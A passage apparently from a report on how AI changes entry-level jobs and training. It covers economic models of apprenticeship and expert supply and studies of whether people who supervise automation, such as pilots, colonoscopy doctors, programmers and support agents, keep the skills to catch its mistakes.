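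Developers at the company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But they had no data on defects or outages, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later. The one company they studied was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so other companies have probably seen smaller increases. Code review is also meant to pass knowledge between developers, and a beginner whose change is approved without comment learns only that it was acceptable.

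Patching, which means installing repairs for security flaws, has grown for a different reason. When an AI system finds a single flaw in a popular program, every organisation that uses the program must find its copies, test the repair, install it, restart the machines and check that they still work. In autumn 2026, AI helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites around the world, and in November the security start-up Calif used AI to help find one in Java. In both cases, organisations faced urgent calls to update, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

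Hurried repairs can also cause faults. The PHP updates led to limited outages. On 17 November, an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the patching had caused some systems to "not come back up". The agency said only that the network failed during routine maintenance. Several large companies had outages the same month, but the evidence does not connect those to AI, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own.

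Waiting to install a patch isn't safe either. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to study published patches and identify the flaws they fix, which lets them attack organisations that haven't installed them yet. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. For now, much of the extra work therefore falls to system administrators, whose numbers the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to shrink, and to the help desks that users call when an update breaks something.

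In security operations, it is less clear whether AI saves more work than it adds. Respondents to ISC2's survey spend more time checking AI, but ISC2 did not measure how many hours AI saved them. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the best system closed more than four-fifths of the alerts on its own. A centre that trusted the system would need far fewer hours of first-tier work, but it would save almost nothing if it wanted a person to reread every closed alert.

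AI therefore creates a need for checking, and employers decide how much checking to pay for. They can hire more reviewers, ask the same reviewers to approve faster, give the checking to another AI system or accept more risk, and the software company did some of each.

### Are first-tier jobs vanishing or becoming supervision?

Many in the security industry expect first-tier analysts to become supervisors of AI agents. Kessel predicts that entry-level staff will validate AI's output and run simulations instead of filtering alerts. The skills listed in job advertisements support this prediction, as does the time ISC2's respondents spend checking. But most of those respondents saw less need for beginners, and young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen across the American economy.

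Employers' records could settle the question better than surveys. The most useful comparison over several years would be between centres that introduced AI agents and similar ones that did not.

| What to measure | If the jobs are vanishing | If they are becoming supervision |
|---|---|---|
| First-tier staff per 10,000 alerts | Falls sharply and stays low | Falls less, or recovers |
| Hours spent rereading alerts that AI closed | Few | Many |
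| AI decisions that first-tier staff overturn | Almost none, because few people check | A steady number, including real attacks |
| Recruits with no previous security job | Few | About as many as before |
| First-tier staff promoted within three years | Few | About as many as before |

The fourth row matters most for training new staff, because a centre could match the supervision column in every other row and still have no jobs for beginners. To check an agent's reasoning about network records, a person must be able to read them, and people used to learn that by sorting alerts. An employer that turns ten first-tier posts into five supervisory ones may fill all five with people who already have several years' experience. Its records would then show a smaller, better paid and more skilled first tier.

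That mixed outcome fits the present evidence better than either simple reading. Employers want staff who can supervise agents, and they struggle to find experienced people but not beginners. Cisco also surveyed 8,000 security leaders in May 2026 about what entry-level candidates most often lacked. The top answers were hands-on experience with AI agents (49%) and technical depth (48%). Many employers want beginners to already have the experience that they used to get in a first job.

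## Why might firms stop training the people they will later need?

Employers who want beginners with experience rely on other employers to provide it. In ten years, a bank with a fraud detector will still need people who can find the detector's faults, but it would save money if its rivals trained them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and several have recently modelled how AI affects it. They mostly assume that AI can replace beginners' work. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) points out that it is unresolved how far AI reduces demand for juniors, and why. The models therefore show only what could happen.

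### Becker's problem

Suppose a bank spends $30,000 teaching a recruit to investigate faults. The training raises the value of the recruit's work from $50,000 to $80,000 a year, at this bank or any other. A rival that spent nothing on training can then offer the recruit $80,000. The bank has to match the offer or lose the recruit, and either way it never recovers its $30,000.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) quotes the economist Gary Becker's 1962 conclusion that the cost of general training, which is useful to many employers, would be "borne by trainees, not by firms". Trainees bear it by accepting low wages while they learn, and recoup it later through higher pay. Firms are more willing to share the cost of training that is useful only to them. Oversight requires both general skills, such as reading a bank's server logs, and knowledge useful only to one employer,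 such as which of that bank's suppliers is careless.

Firms do sometimes pay for general training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in 1999 that this can happen when training raises a worker's productivity more than their market wage. If rivals offered the trained recruit only $70,000, the bank would keep $10,000 a year and recover its training costs in three years.

If the firm doesn't pay for training, the trainee has to, and few can. Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, gives the example of a novice who wants to buy a master sushi chef's expertise, which would cost far more than the novice could afford. The novice can't easily borrow the money either, because a lender cannot repossess what someone has learned. Novices therefore work cheaply in exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that a law firm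 can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts, which covers the associate's salary and makes the training worthwhile for the firm. A junior security analyst makes a similar bargain, sorting alerts all night while learning what normal activity looks like.

If AI sorts alerts for almost nothing, junior analysts can no longer cover the cost of their training by doing that work. Becker worried that rivals would poach workers once they were trained. Garicano adds the worry that juniors might produce nothing of value while they train.

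### How much better than AI must an expert be?

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out when this bargain can survive. Their answer depends on one number:

Expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained worker ÷ output of a novice who is just better than AI

Compare the hourly value of what a trained worker produces using AI with that of a novice who is just better than AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training a novice is at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. Suppose a trained analyst using AI handles cases worth $150 an hour. If a novice just better than AI handles cases worth $50 an hour, the ratio is 3, so training is still at least as profitable as before. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $75 an hour to beat it, the ratio falls to 2, and training may be less profitable than before.

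The constant comes from how an employer would pace the training. Garicano and Rayo (2017) had already found in *Relational knowledge transfers* that the most profitable plan starts with just enough free teaching for the novice to produce 1/e of full output, or about 37%. The novice then earns the rest of the knowledge by working.

A simplified calculation shows why. A novice who could earn x a year elsewhere will work unpaid only if the year's teaching is worth at least x. At an interest rate of r, the ability to produce one more dollar every year is worth 1/r dollars, so the teaching must raise the novice's output by a fraction r each year. This growth exactly offsets the lower present value of later years, which makes every year of training worth the same to the employer. If the novice starts at a share s of full output, training takes ln(1/s)/r years, where ln is the natural logarithm,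 and:

Employer's gain, in years of full output = s × ln(1/s) ÷ r

The gain is largest when the novice's starting level, s, is 1/e. A higher starting level makes each year of the apprenticeship worth more but also makes the apprenticeship shorter.

AI sets a minimum for s, because a novice who is no better than AI has nothing to sell. With a ratio of 3, AI produces a third of full output. That minimum is below 37%, so it doesn't affect the plan. With a ratio of 2, the novice has to start at half of full output. The table shows the formula's results at an interest rate of 10%.

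| Ratio | Novice's starting output | Years of training | Employer's gain, in years of full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

A ratio of 2 shortens the training by almost a third but reduces the employer's gain by only about 6%, so the career is not in immediate danger just below the threshold. At a ratio of 1.25, the employer loses half the gain and will stop hiring novices if recruiting and preparing one costs as much as two years of full output.

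AI can also raise what trained people produce, which increases the gain at any given ratio. In Abraham Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an article for Kellogg Insight, Rayo calls the result a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. If the floor rises faster, Rayo suggests, trainees could accept lower pay after training, governments could subsidise apprenticeships, or universities could teach students enough to start above AI's level. The first option would be expensive for trainees and the second for taxpayers.

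Garicano and Rayo's theory covers one expert and one novice, so it leaves out how firms compete for staff. It also assumes that an employer knows what a trained person adds to AI, which is especially hard to measure for oversight. If a bank's fraud detector works properly all year, the employee who is best at finding its faults may appear to have added nothing. A bank that judged by an ordinary year would underestimate what trained people add and might stop training people it needed.

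Employers could also start novices on harder work. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), only this kind of entry-level work still produces experts once AI does the routine tasks. But the remaining tasks are the hardest in the firm, and juniors will do them worse than seniors. Training juniors used to provide the firm with cheap labour, but now it would lower the quality of the firm's work. For example, a bank would have to let a second-year analyst lead the investigation while customers' cards were being refused, which few managers would choose to do.

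### Learning from weaker mentors

Skills can decline even if every beginner still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which novices learn tacit knowledge by working beside experts. Each expert runs one project with N routine tasks. Machines can do I of these tasks and the expert hires novices for the rest, so each working expert trains N − I novices. In the next generation, these novices have the same skill as their mentor and train novices of their own.

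Because each expert needs more than one novice, there aren't enough novices for everyone. They go to the better experts, and the weakest experts train nobody. The average skill of working experts therefore rises with each generation:

Growth factor per generation = (N − I)^θ

θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's numerical example, N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is one half. Each working expert trains 1.7 novices, so the best 59% of experts train the whole next generation. Output grows by 30% per generation.

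If machines take over another half a task, each expert needs only 1.2 novices. The novices that the best experts no longer hire go to experts who previously had none, so the share of experts who train novices rises to 83%. Nobody is unemployed, but some novices now learn from worse mentors and later pass on what they learned, so growth falls to 10% per generation.

By Ide's equation, automation at first raises output by 68%, because machines do the tasks better than novices and more experts are working. One generation later, output is 41% higher than it would have been without the new machines. The gain falls to 19% after two generations and disappears after three.

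Ide traces the problem to novices' lack of money. Training under the best expert would be worth a great deal to a novice over a career, but the novice can't borrow to pay for it and can't accept a wage below zero. The best experts therefore have too little reason to keep training novices whose work machines could do.

The outcome reverses if automation lets experts take on enough extra projects. In Ide's example, each expert would have to run about 42% more projects to train as many novices as before, and growth would speed up if experts ran more than that. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the gloomier outcome better, perhaps because AI has not yet saved experts enough time or because they can supervise only so much work. The second explanation matches what He and colleagues saw at a software company where reviewers could not keep up with developers who used AI.

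In the main model, Ide assumes that novices copy their mentor's skill exactly and learn equally well from every routine task, though extensions relax both assumptions. Ide cites some evidence that mentors matter. Emanuel and others found that young engineers at a large company who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. It is much less certain whether AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors. So far there are only anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

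Beginners might also try less hard to learn. In a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), AI agents replace people's effort to learn, which erodes shared knowledge.

### Firms that each train too little

A bank that automates its help desk reduces the number of experienced people available to every bank. If fifty banks recruit from the same pool, the bank that automates bears about a fiftieth of this loss but keeps all of the savings. A bank cannot preserve the pool on its own by choosing not to automate, and no beginner can offer to work for a wage low enough to change its decision.

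Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) model this problem in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*. In their model, workers learn faster when people do more of the tasks, and they become managers once they have learned enough. Managers also use AI to create and maintain new tasks for workers, so cheaper AI can remove junior work and add to it at the same time.

If people can learn a great deal on the job, an economy with the same technology and the same workers can settle into either of two lasting states.

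| | High learning | Low learning |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of workers' tasks | Limited | Extensive or complete |
| Workers' pay before promotion | Lower | Higher |
| Total output and newcomers' lifetime welfare | Higher | Lower |
| Firms' profits | About the same | About the same |
| Effect of cheaper AI on learning | Speeds it up | Slows it down |

Each state sustains itself. In the high-learning state, low wages make automation less attractive, so people keep most of the tasks. They learn quickly and become skilled managers, who create more tasks for the next beginners. In the low-learning state, firms automate more tasks and workers learn less, which leaves less managerial skill to create new tasks. As AI gets cheaper, firms may automate all junior work, and learning on the job may stop. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a "human-capital trap". Firms make about the same profit in both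 states, so they would get little warning from their accounts.

A general tax on AI could make things worse, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work. Afrouzi and colleagues instead propose taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising spending on new tasks at the same rate. The rate should be highest when the economy is closest to the trap. Under this scheme, the bank would pay tax on what it saved by letting AI close complaints, and receive a subsidy for using AI to monitor systems that nobody had watched before.

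In practice, one AI subscription might do both jobs, and the bank would have good reason to describe its spending as task creation. The theory also doesn't predict which state an economy will end up in. It assumes that learning depends only on how many tasks people do, so a hundred password resets would teach as much as a hundred investigations. An economy where people learn less on the job has only one lasting state, and the usual results about automation apply.

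### When beginners turn the career down

The supply of experts can shrink even if firms are willing to train people and nobody has trouble borrowing. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show that automating junior work can make an economy poorer in the long run even when its markets work perfectly. This happens because automation changes when people earn their money, and young people respond to that change.

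In their model, young people choose between two careers. One has a ladder, with a junior stage that everyone must complete before senior work. The other pays the same when people are young and old and requires no experience. Output in the career with a ladder is:

Output = S^α × (J + k)^(1−α)

S is senior work, J is junior work done by people, and k is junior work done by machines. The weight of senior work, α, is more than one half, so senior work pays better. Once machines are cheap enough to use, employers pay a junior no more than the machine costs. Wages are then:

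Senior wage = α × ((1−α) ÷ junior wage)^((1−α)/α)

Suppose α is 0.6. Before automation, a junior earns 0.40 and a senior 0.60. If a machine can do the junior's work for 0.36, the junior wage falls to 0.36. The senior wage rises to about 0.644, or 0.6 × (0.40 ÷ 0.36)^(2/3), because cheaper junior work makes senior work more productive.

Total pay over a career has risen slightly, from 1.000 to 1.004, but more of it comes late. People value early pay more because they can save it or avoid borrowing. If the two stages are twenty years apart and the interest rate is 3.5%, a dollar of senior pay is worth half as much to someone starting out as a dollar of early pay. The table compares careers with senior pay discounted in this way.

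| Saving from automation | Junior wage | Senior wage | Total pay | Value to a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.644 | 1.004 | 0.682 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 1.105 | 1.265 | 0.713 |

A 10% saving makes the career worth less to a beginner, so fewer people start it, but a 60% saving raises senior pay so much that the career becomes more attractive.

Output falls because the people who leave would have produced more by staying. The other career pays 1 in each stage, which is worth 1.5 to a beginner. Someone 2.14 times as productive as the standard worker in the table would value the career with a ladder at about the same amount, so they could choose either. But they would produce 2.14 over a lifetime in the career with a ladder and only 2 in the other. When automation leads such a person to choose the other career, the economy loses the difference.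 If automation saves very little, the savings do not make up for these losses.

The damage takes a generation to appear. Output rises at first because the economy still has all the seniors who trained before automation. Those seniors gain most, since they receive the higher senior wage without having earned the lower junior wage.

In Ide's model, beginners have no way to pay for good training, and in Afrouzi and colleagues' model, firms ignore how their automation affects everyone else. Fixing either failure could increase total income. The policy problem is harder in Asriyan and colleagues' model, which assumes no such failure. They prove that any policy that prevents the fall in output must make somebody worse off, such as today's senior workers. A government might still choose to protect future workers at senior workers' expense.

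Asriyan and colleagues also consider the case where people can take senior jobs without training but do them less well. Letting people do so does not solve the problem and can make it worse, because more people skip the badly paid junior years. A bank might fill all its overseer jobs this way and still have fewer people who could find a difficult fault.

#### What happened with robots

Robots provide a test because in the United States they took over more junior than senior work. Asriyan and colleagues estimate that robots could do 21% of the tasks in occupations that need little experience, and 6% of those in occupations that need more. They fitted their model to the US economy of 1980, counting people outside the labour force as those who had not chosen a career with a ladder. If robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by about 30%, as an earlier study found, long-run output in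 the model rises by 2.6%. It would have risen by about 3.5% if automation had not pushed people out of careers with a ladder, so the change in career choices removed about a quarter of the possible gain.

They also compared US industries between 1970 and 2020. For each industry, they measured whether the workers most exposed to robots in 1980 were mainly younger or older. In industries where exposure leaned one standard deviation more towards the young, employment later fell by about 10% more. The average age of workers and individual workers' yearly pay growth also rose in these industries. The theory predicts all three changes.

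The comparison controls for each industry's total exposure to robots, and the employment result holds with a different measure of exposure. But this evidence is weaker than an experiment, because other changes, such as competition from imports, might also have hit industries with many exposed young workers. Asriyan and colleagues advise caution about their estimates for the whole economy because their model is deliberately simple.

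AI has not followed this pattern so far. If beginners were turning down careers because of low starting pay, salaries in occupations exposed to AI should have fallen. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries had hardly changed while hiring of young people had slowed. So it seems more likely that employers are offering fewer first jobs than that young people are refusing them, though pay may take longer to adjust.

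### Keeping people in reserve

An employer that knows its AI will sometimes fail has a reason to keep people in practice. Singh and colleagues model a firm whose AI system does better work than its staff but occasionally fails. The firm chooses how much work to give its staff. Giving them more practice lowers output now but leaves them better able to take over when the AI fails.

If workers cannot leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled staff, because they have the most to learn. If workers can move to other firms, they prefer jobs that build valuable skills, and a firm with fixed pay scales can attract them by offering practice. The people it most wants to attract are already nearly as good as the AI, so it may move practice from its least skilled staff to its most skilled.

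More reliable AI reduces the need for a reserve, so a firm may train fewer people as its system improves. This can be sensible for the firm. But Singh and colleagues measure output as the share of a standard workload that the firm completes correctly, which leaves out much of the harm a rare failure can do, such as when Bank of America cardholders had their accounts frozen. A firm that ignores such harm will keep too small a reserve.

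### When would a shortage appear?

Firms might correct the problem themselves once experienced staff become scarce. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms with a fixed number of tasks, done by juniors and seniors. When AI makes staff more productive, the firms need fewer people. They already have their seniors, so they stop hiring juniors, and their staffing changes from a pyramid to a diamond. Davenport reports that executives at a financial company were discussing the same change. As seniors leave over the following years, too few juniors have trained to replace them, so the firms start hiring again. If the productivity gain is large enough, hiring swings between freezes and surges before it settles.

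In the long run, the number of juniors that firms need for each senior depends only on how quickly people learn and leave:

Juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave each year ÷ (share of juniors who learn enough × share of juniors who stay)

Suppose 10% of seniors leave each year, 10% of juniors learn enough for promotion, and 80% of juniors stay. To replace the seniors who leave, firms then need 0.10 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80), or 1.25, juniors per senior. Making everyone more productive does not change this ratio, so firms eventually return to a pyramid, with more juniors than seniors. A diamond, with fewer juniors than seniors, lasts only if juniors learn faster. If twice as many juniors learned enough each year, firms would need about 0.63 per senior.

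This is the most hopeful of the models, but recovery depends on juniors still doing useful work. Friebel and colleagues assume that firms use juniors to fill the gaps seniors leave, whereas a real firm might use AI. Even if firms recover, young people who look for a first job during a hiring freeze become a "lost cohort" with few chances to learn.

An invented example shows how long the delay could be. Suppose a country has 10,000 qualified overseers, who each work for 25 years after qualifying. Employers hire 1,000 juniors a year, and 40% of them qualify after six years. The rest leave for other work. Each year 400 people qualify and 400 retire, so the number of overseers stays constant:

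Overseers = juniors hired per year × share who qualify × years worked after qualifying = 1,000 × 0.4 × 25 = 10,000

Employers then cut junior hiring by 20%, to 800 a year. The cut is close to the 19% employment gap in the payroll records, which probably overstates AI's effect.

| Years after the cut | Overseers if 40% still qualify | Overseers if 50% qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
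| 6 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| 31 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

For six years the number of overseers stays the same, because everyone who qualifies joined before the cut. After that, only 320 people qualify each year while 400 retire, so the country loses 80 overseers a year. The number stops falling after 31 years, when the smaller groups start to retire.

If half the juniors qualified, 800 recruits would still produce 400 overseers a year. Employers might reach that share by choosing recruits more carefully, persuading more of them to stay or teaching them better. But the share could fall if AI did the work juniors used to learn from.

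Having 8,000 overseers is not necessarily a shortage either, because they could do the work of 10,000 if AI let each of them look after 25% more systems. But if the number of systems doubled over the same 31 years, even 10,000 overseers would be too few unless each could look after twice as many.

Correcting a mistake would also be slow. Suppose employers notice it after 16 years, when the country has 9,200 overseers, and immediately resume hiring 1,000 juniors a year. The new recruits need six years to qualify, so the number of overseers keeps falling until it reaches 8,720. It stays there until year 31 and does not return to 10,000 until year 47. Employers could recover faster by hiring more than 1,000 a year, but they would have fewer experienced people to teach the recruits.

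## Do people who supervise AI keep the skill to catch its mistakes?

A country could keep all its overseers and still lose the ability to repair its automated systems if they forgot how to find faults or never learned. Studies of pilots, doctors, programmers and customer-support agents suggest that this can happen, but also that people sometimes learn from AI and keep what they learn. Which happens seems to depend a lot on how much of the work people still do themselves.

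### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls a process and a human operator takes over when the computer fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to watch the system and deal with its failures, which are rare and often hard to handle.

Handling a failure takes more skill than normal running, but an operator who supervises an automated plant has had less practice than one who runs it by hand. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't easily tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from the corrections. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive up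 to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

In 1983, former manual operators supervised automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later operators to have. Classroom teaching alone would not give later operators these skills, because people develop them by acting and seeing what happens. A plant might therefore run well for decades and get into trouble only after its first supervisors retired.

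Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't properly check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

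Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience from their ordinary work. By this reasoning, a bank's analysts would keep their skills if their fraud detector failed every week, but not if it failed every three years.

Bainbridge based her paper's argument on earlier research, much of it about controlling machinery by hand. Testing whether the argument holds for people who supervise AI requires experiments and field studies.

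### How to tell whether AI has changed a skill

People can miss an AI system's mistake because of deskilling or inattention. Deskilling can mean that experts' skill has faded or that beginners never acquired it. Inattention can affect anyone, but it can end as soon as the person concentrates.

Comparing people before and after they use AI is not enough to detect a change in skill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a better measure, which in simplified form is:

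Skill effect = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance the same person would have had without AI

Suppose an experienced analyst working alone could find the cause of 80% of faults before using AI, and 70% after a year of using it. If the bank's systems became more complicated that year, the analyst might have fallen to 75% even without AI, so the effect of AI would be −5 points, not −10. A beginner might improve from 40% to 50% over the same year, but if they would have reached 65% without AI, the effect is −15 points.

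Nobody can observe how a person who used AI would have done without it, so every study needs a substitute for that outcome. How much the study can prove depends largely on how good the substitute is.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have supervised automation for longer than almost anyone. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying without automation, but only two still practised steering without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to move the controls.

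The pilots could still steer by hand. During the arrival, they missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes when flying by hand than the autopilot did, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They did worst with partial automation. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while steering by hand with the computer controlling the engines, and only 2 of 32 when they controlled the engines too.

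Keeping track of the flight, which none of the pilots had been practising, was much harder for them. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed the route without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could operate the old navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

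Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
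| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but many were slow to check it or to act on what they found. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling faults did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults.

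This fits an experiment published in 1971, in which Mengelkoch and others trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated considerably. Practice rules reflect this difference. As Casner and colleagues described the rules in 2014, pilots could go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly without passengers under visual rules, but only six months if they wanted to fly on instruments. Airline pilots fly far too often to reach either limit, but their problem is that automation does much of the flying.

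Other studies are less reassuring about steering. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and concluded that automation erodes fine control. These results may be compatible with the simulator study, which counted altitude errors only when they exceeded 300 feet and could have missed a smaller loss of precision.

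These results don't prove that automation caused the weaknesses, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating by hand. The pattern is still worrying for oversight, because diagnosing a failing system depends much more on the skills that had weakened than on those that had lasted.

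### Doctors after AI arrived

A study of colonoscopy comes closer to measuring a change. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the AI was on for some days and off for others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its arrival. The doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and the fall remained after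 adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The main difficulty is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. Doctors using AI in the second period also found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, no more than without AI in the first, which suggests that the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

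*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. Budzyń and colleagues did not know how long doctors spent examining each bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which the researchers admit could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

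Even if AI did cause the fall, it may not have eroded the doctors' skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time alone could not explain their result, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if a few months of using AI undid an average of 27 years' experience. Inattention is more plausible over such a short time, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused without the AI.

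A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. The study compared over 4,700 examinations of similar patients, according to an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who began with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even when working without AI, while those who began lower stayed about the same.

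Three years is a much better test of lasting change than three months. But this study was also observational, excluded examinations by novices, and had developers of the AI system on its team. The doctors also kept working in rooms without AI, which gave them regular practice. A hospital that put AI in every room might see a different result. The two studies leave open whether AI erodes experienced doctors' skill, and neither covers people who are still learning.

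### Programmers learning something new

Randomised experiments can give a clearer answer for learners, because a group without AI shows how the others would probably have done without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half could also ask an AI chat assistant that was able to write complete solutions. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

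The programmers with AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code) and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Some errors forced people to understand how Trio works.

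Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the AI.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
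| Asked AI repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the people who used AI for debugging, the skill an overseer most needs, scored worst and were the slowest.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested knowledge immediately, so it can't show what happens over a career. The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been programming for seven years or more. They also had less reason to learn Trio than people whose jobs depend on it. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that write and run code by themselves to leave people with even less understanding, but they did not test this.

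Other experiments show that AI's effect on learning depends on the form of help it gives. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. In a trial by Bastani and others with about a thousand school mathematics students, a standard chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm on the exam. In a study of 120 people by Barcaui, those who had used a chatbot freely while studying scored 11 percentage points lower on a test 45 days later than those who had studied in the usual way.

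In some studies, people's skills improved after they used AI. Contractor and Reyes found that people with access to an AI assistant later did better on a test without it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and kept most of the gain a week later. In a trial by Kumar and others, 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI judged their attempts, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation. The roles in that trial were the reverse of those in human oversight, because people did the task and the AI reviewed it.

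Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skill across the population. The experiments are small, and the companies that hold records of millions of AI conversations do not test what users can do without AI. Researchers also have not proven that doing more of the thinking is what protects learning, because they have randomly assigned different kinds of AI help but not how much thinking people do.

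### Support agents who learned from AI

The strongest evidence that workers can learn from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents for a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced a tool that read each chat and suggested replies, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. The tool was trained on past conversations, including how the best agents handled theirs.

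Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly. New agents without the tool took eight to ten months to go from about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months.

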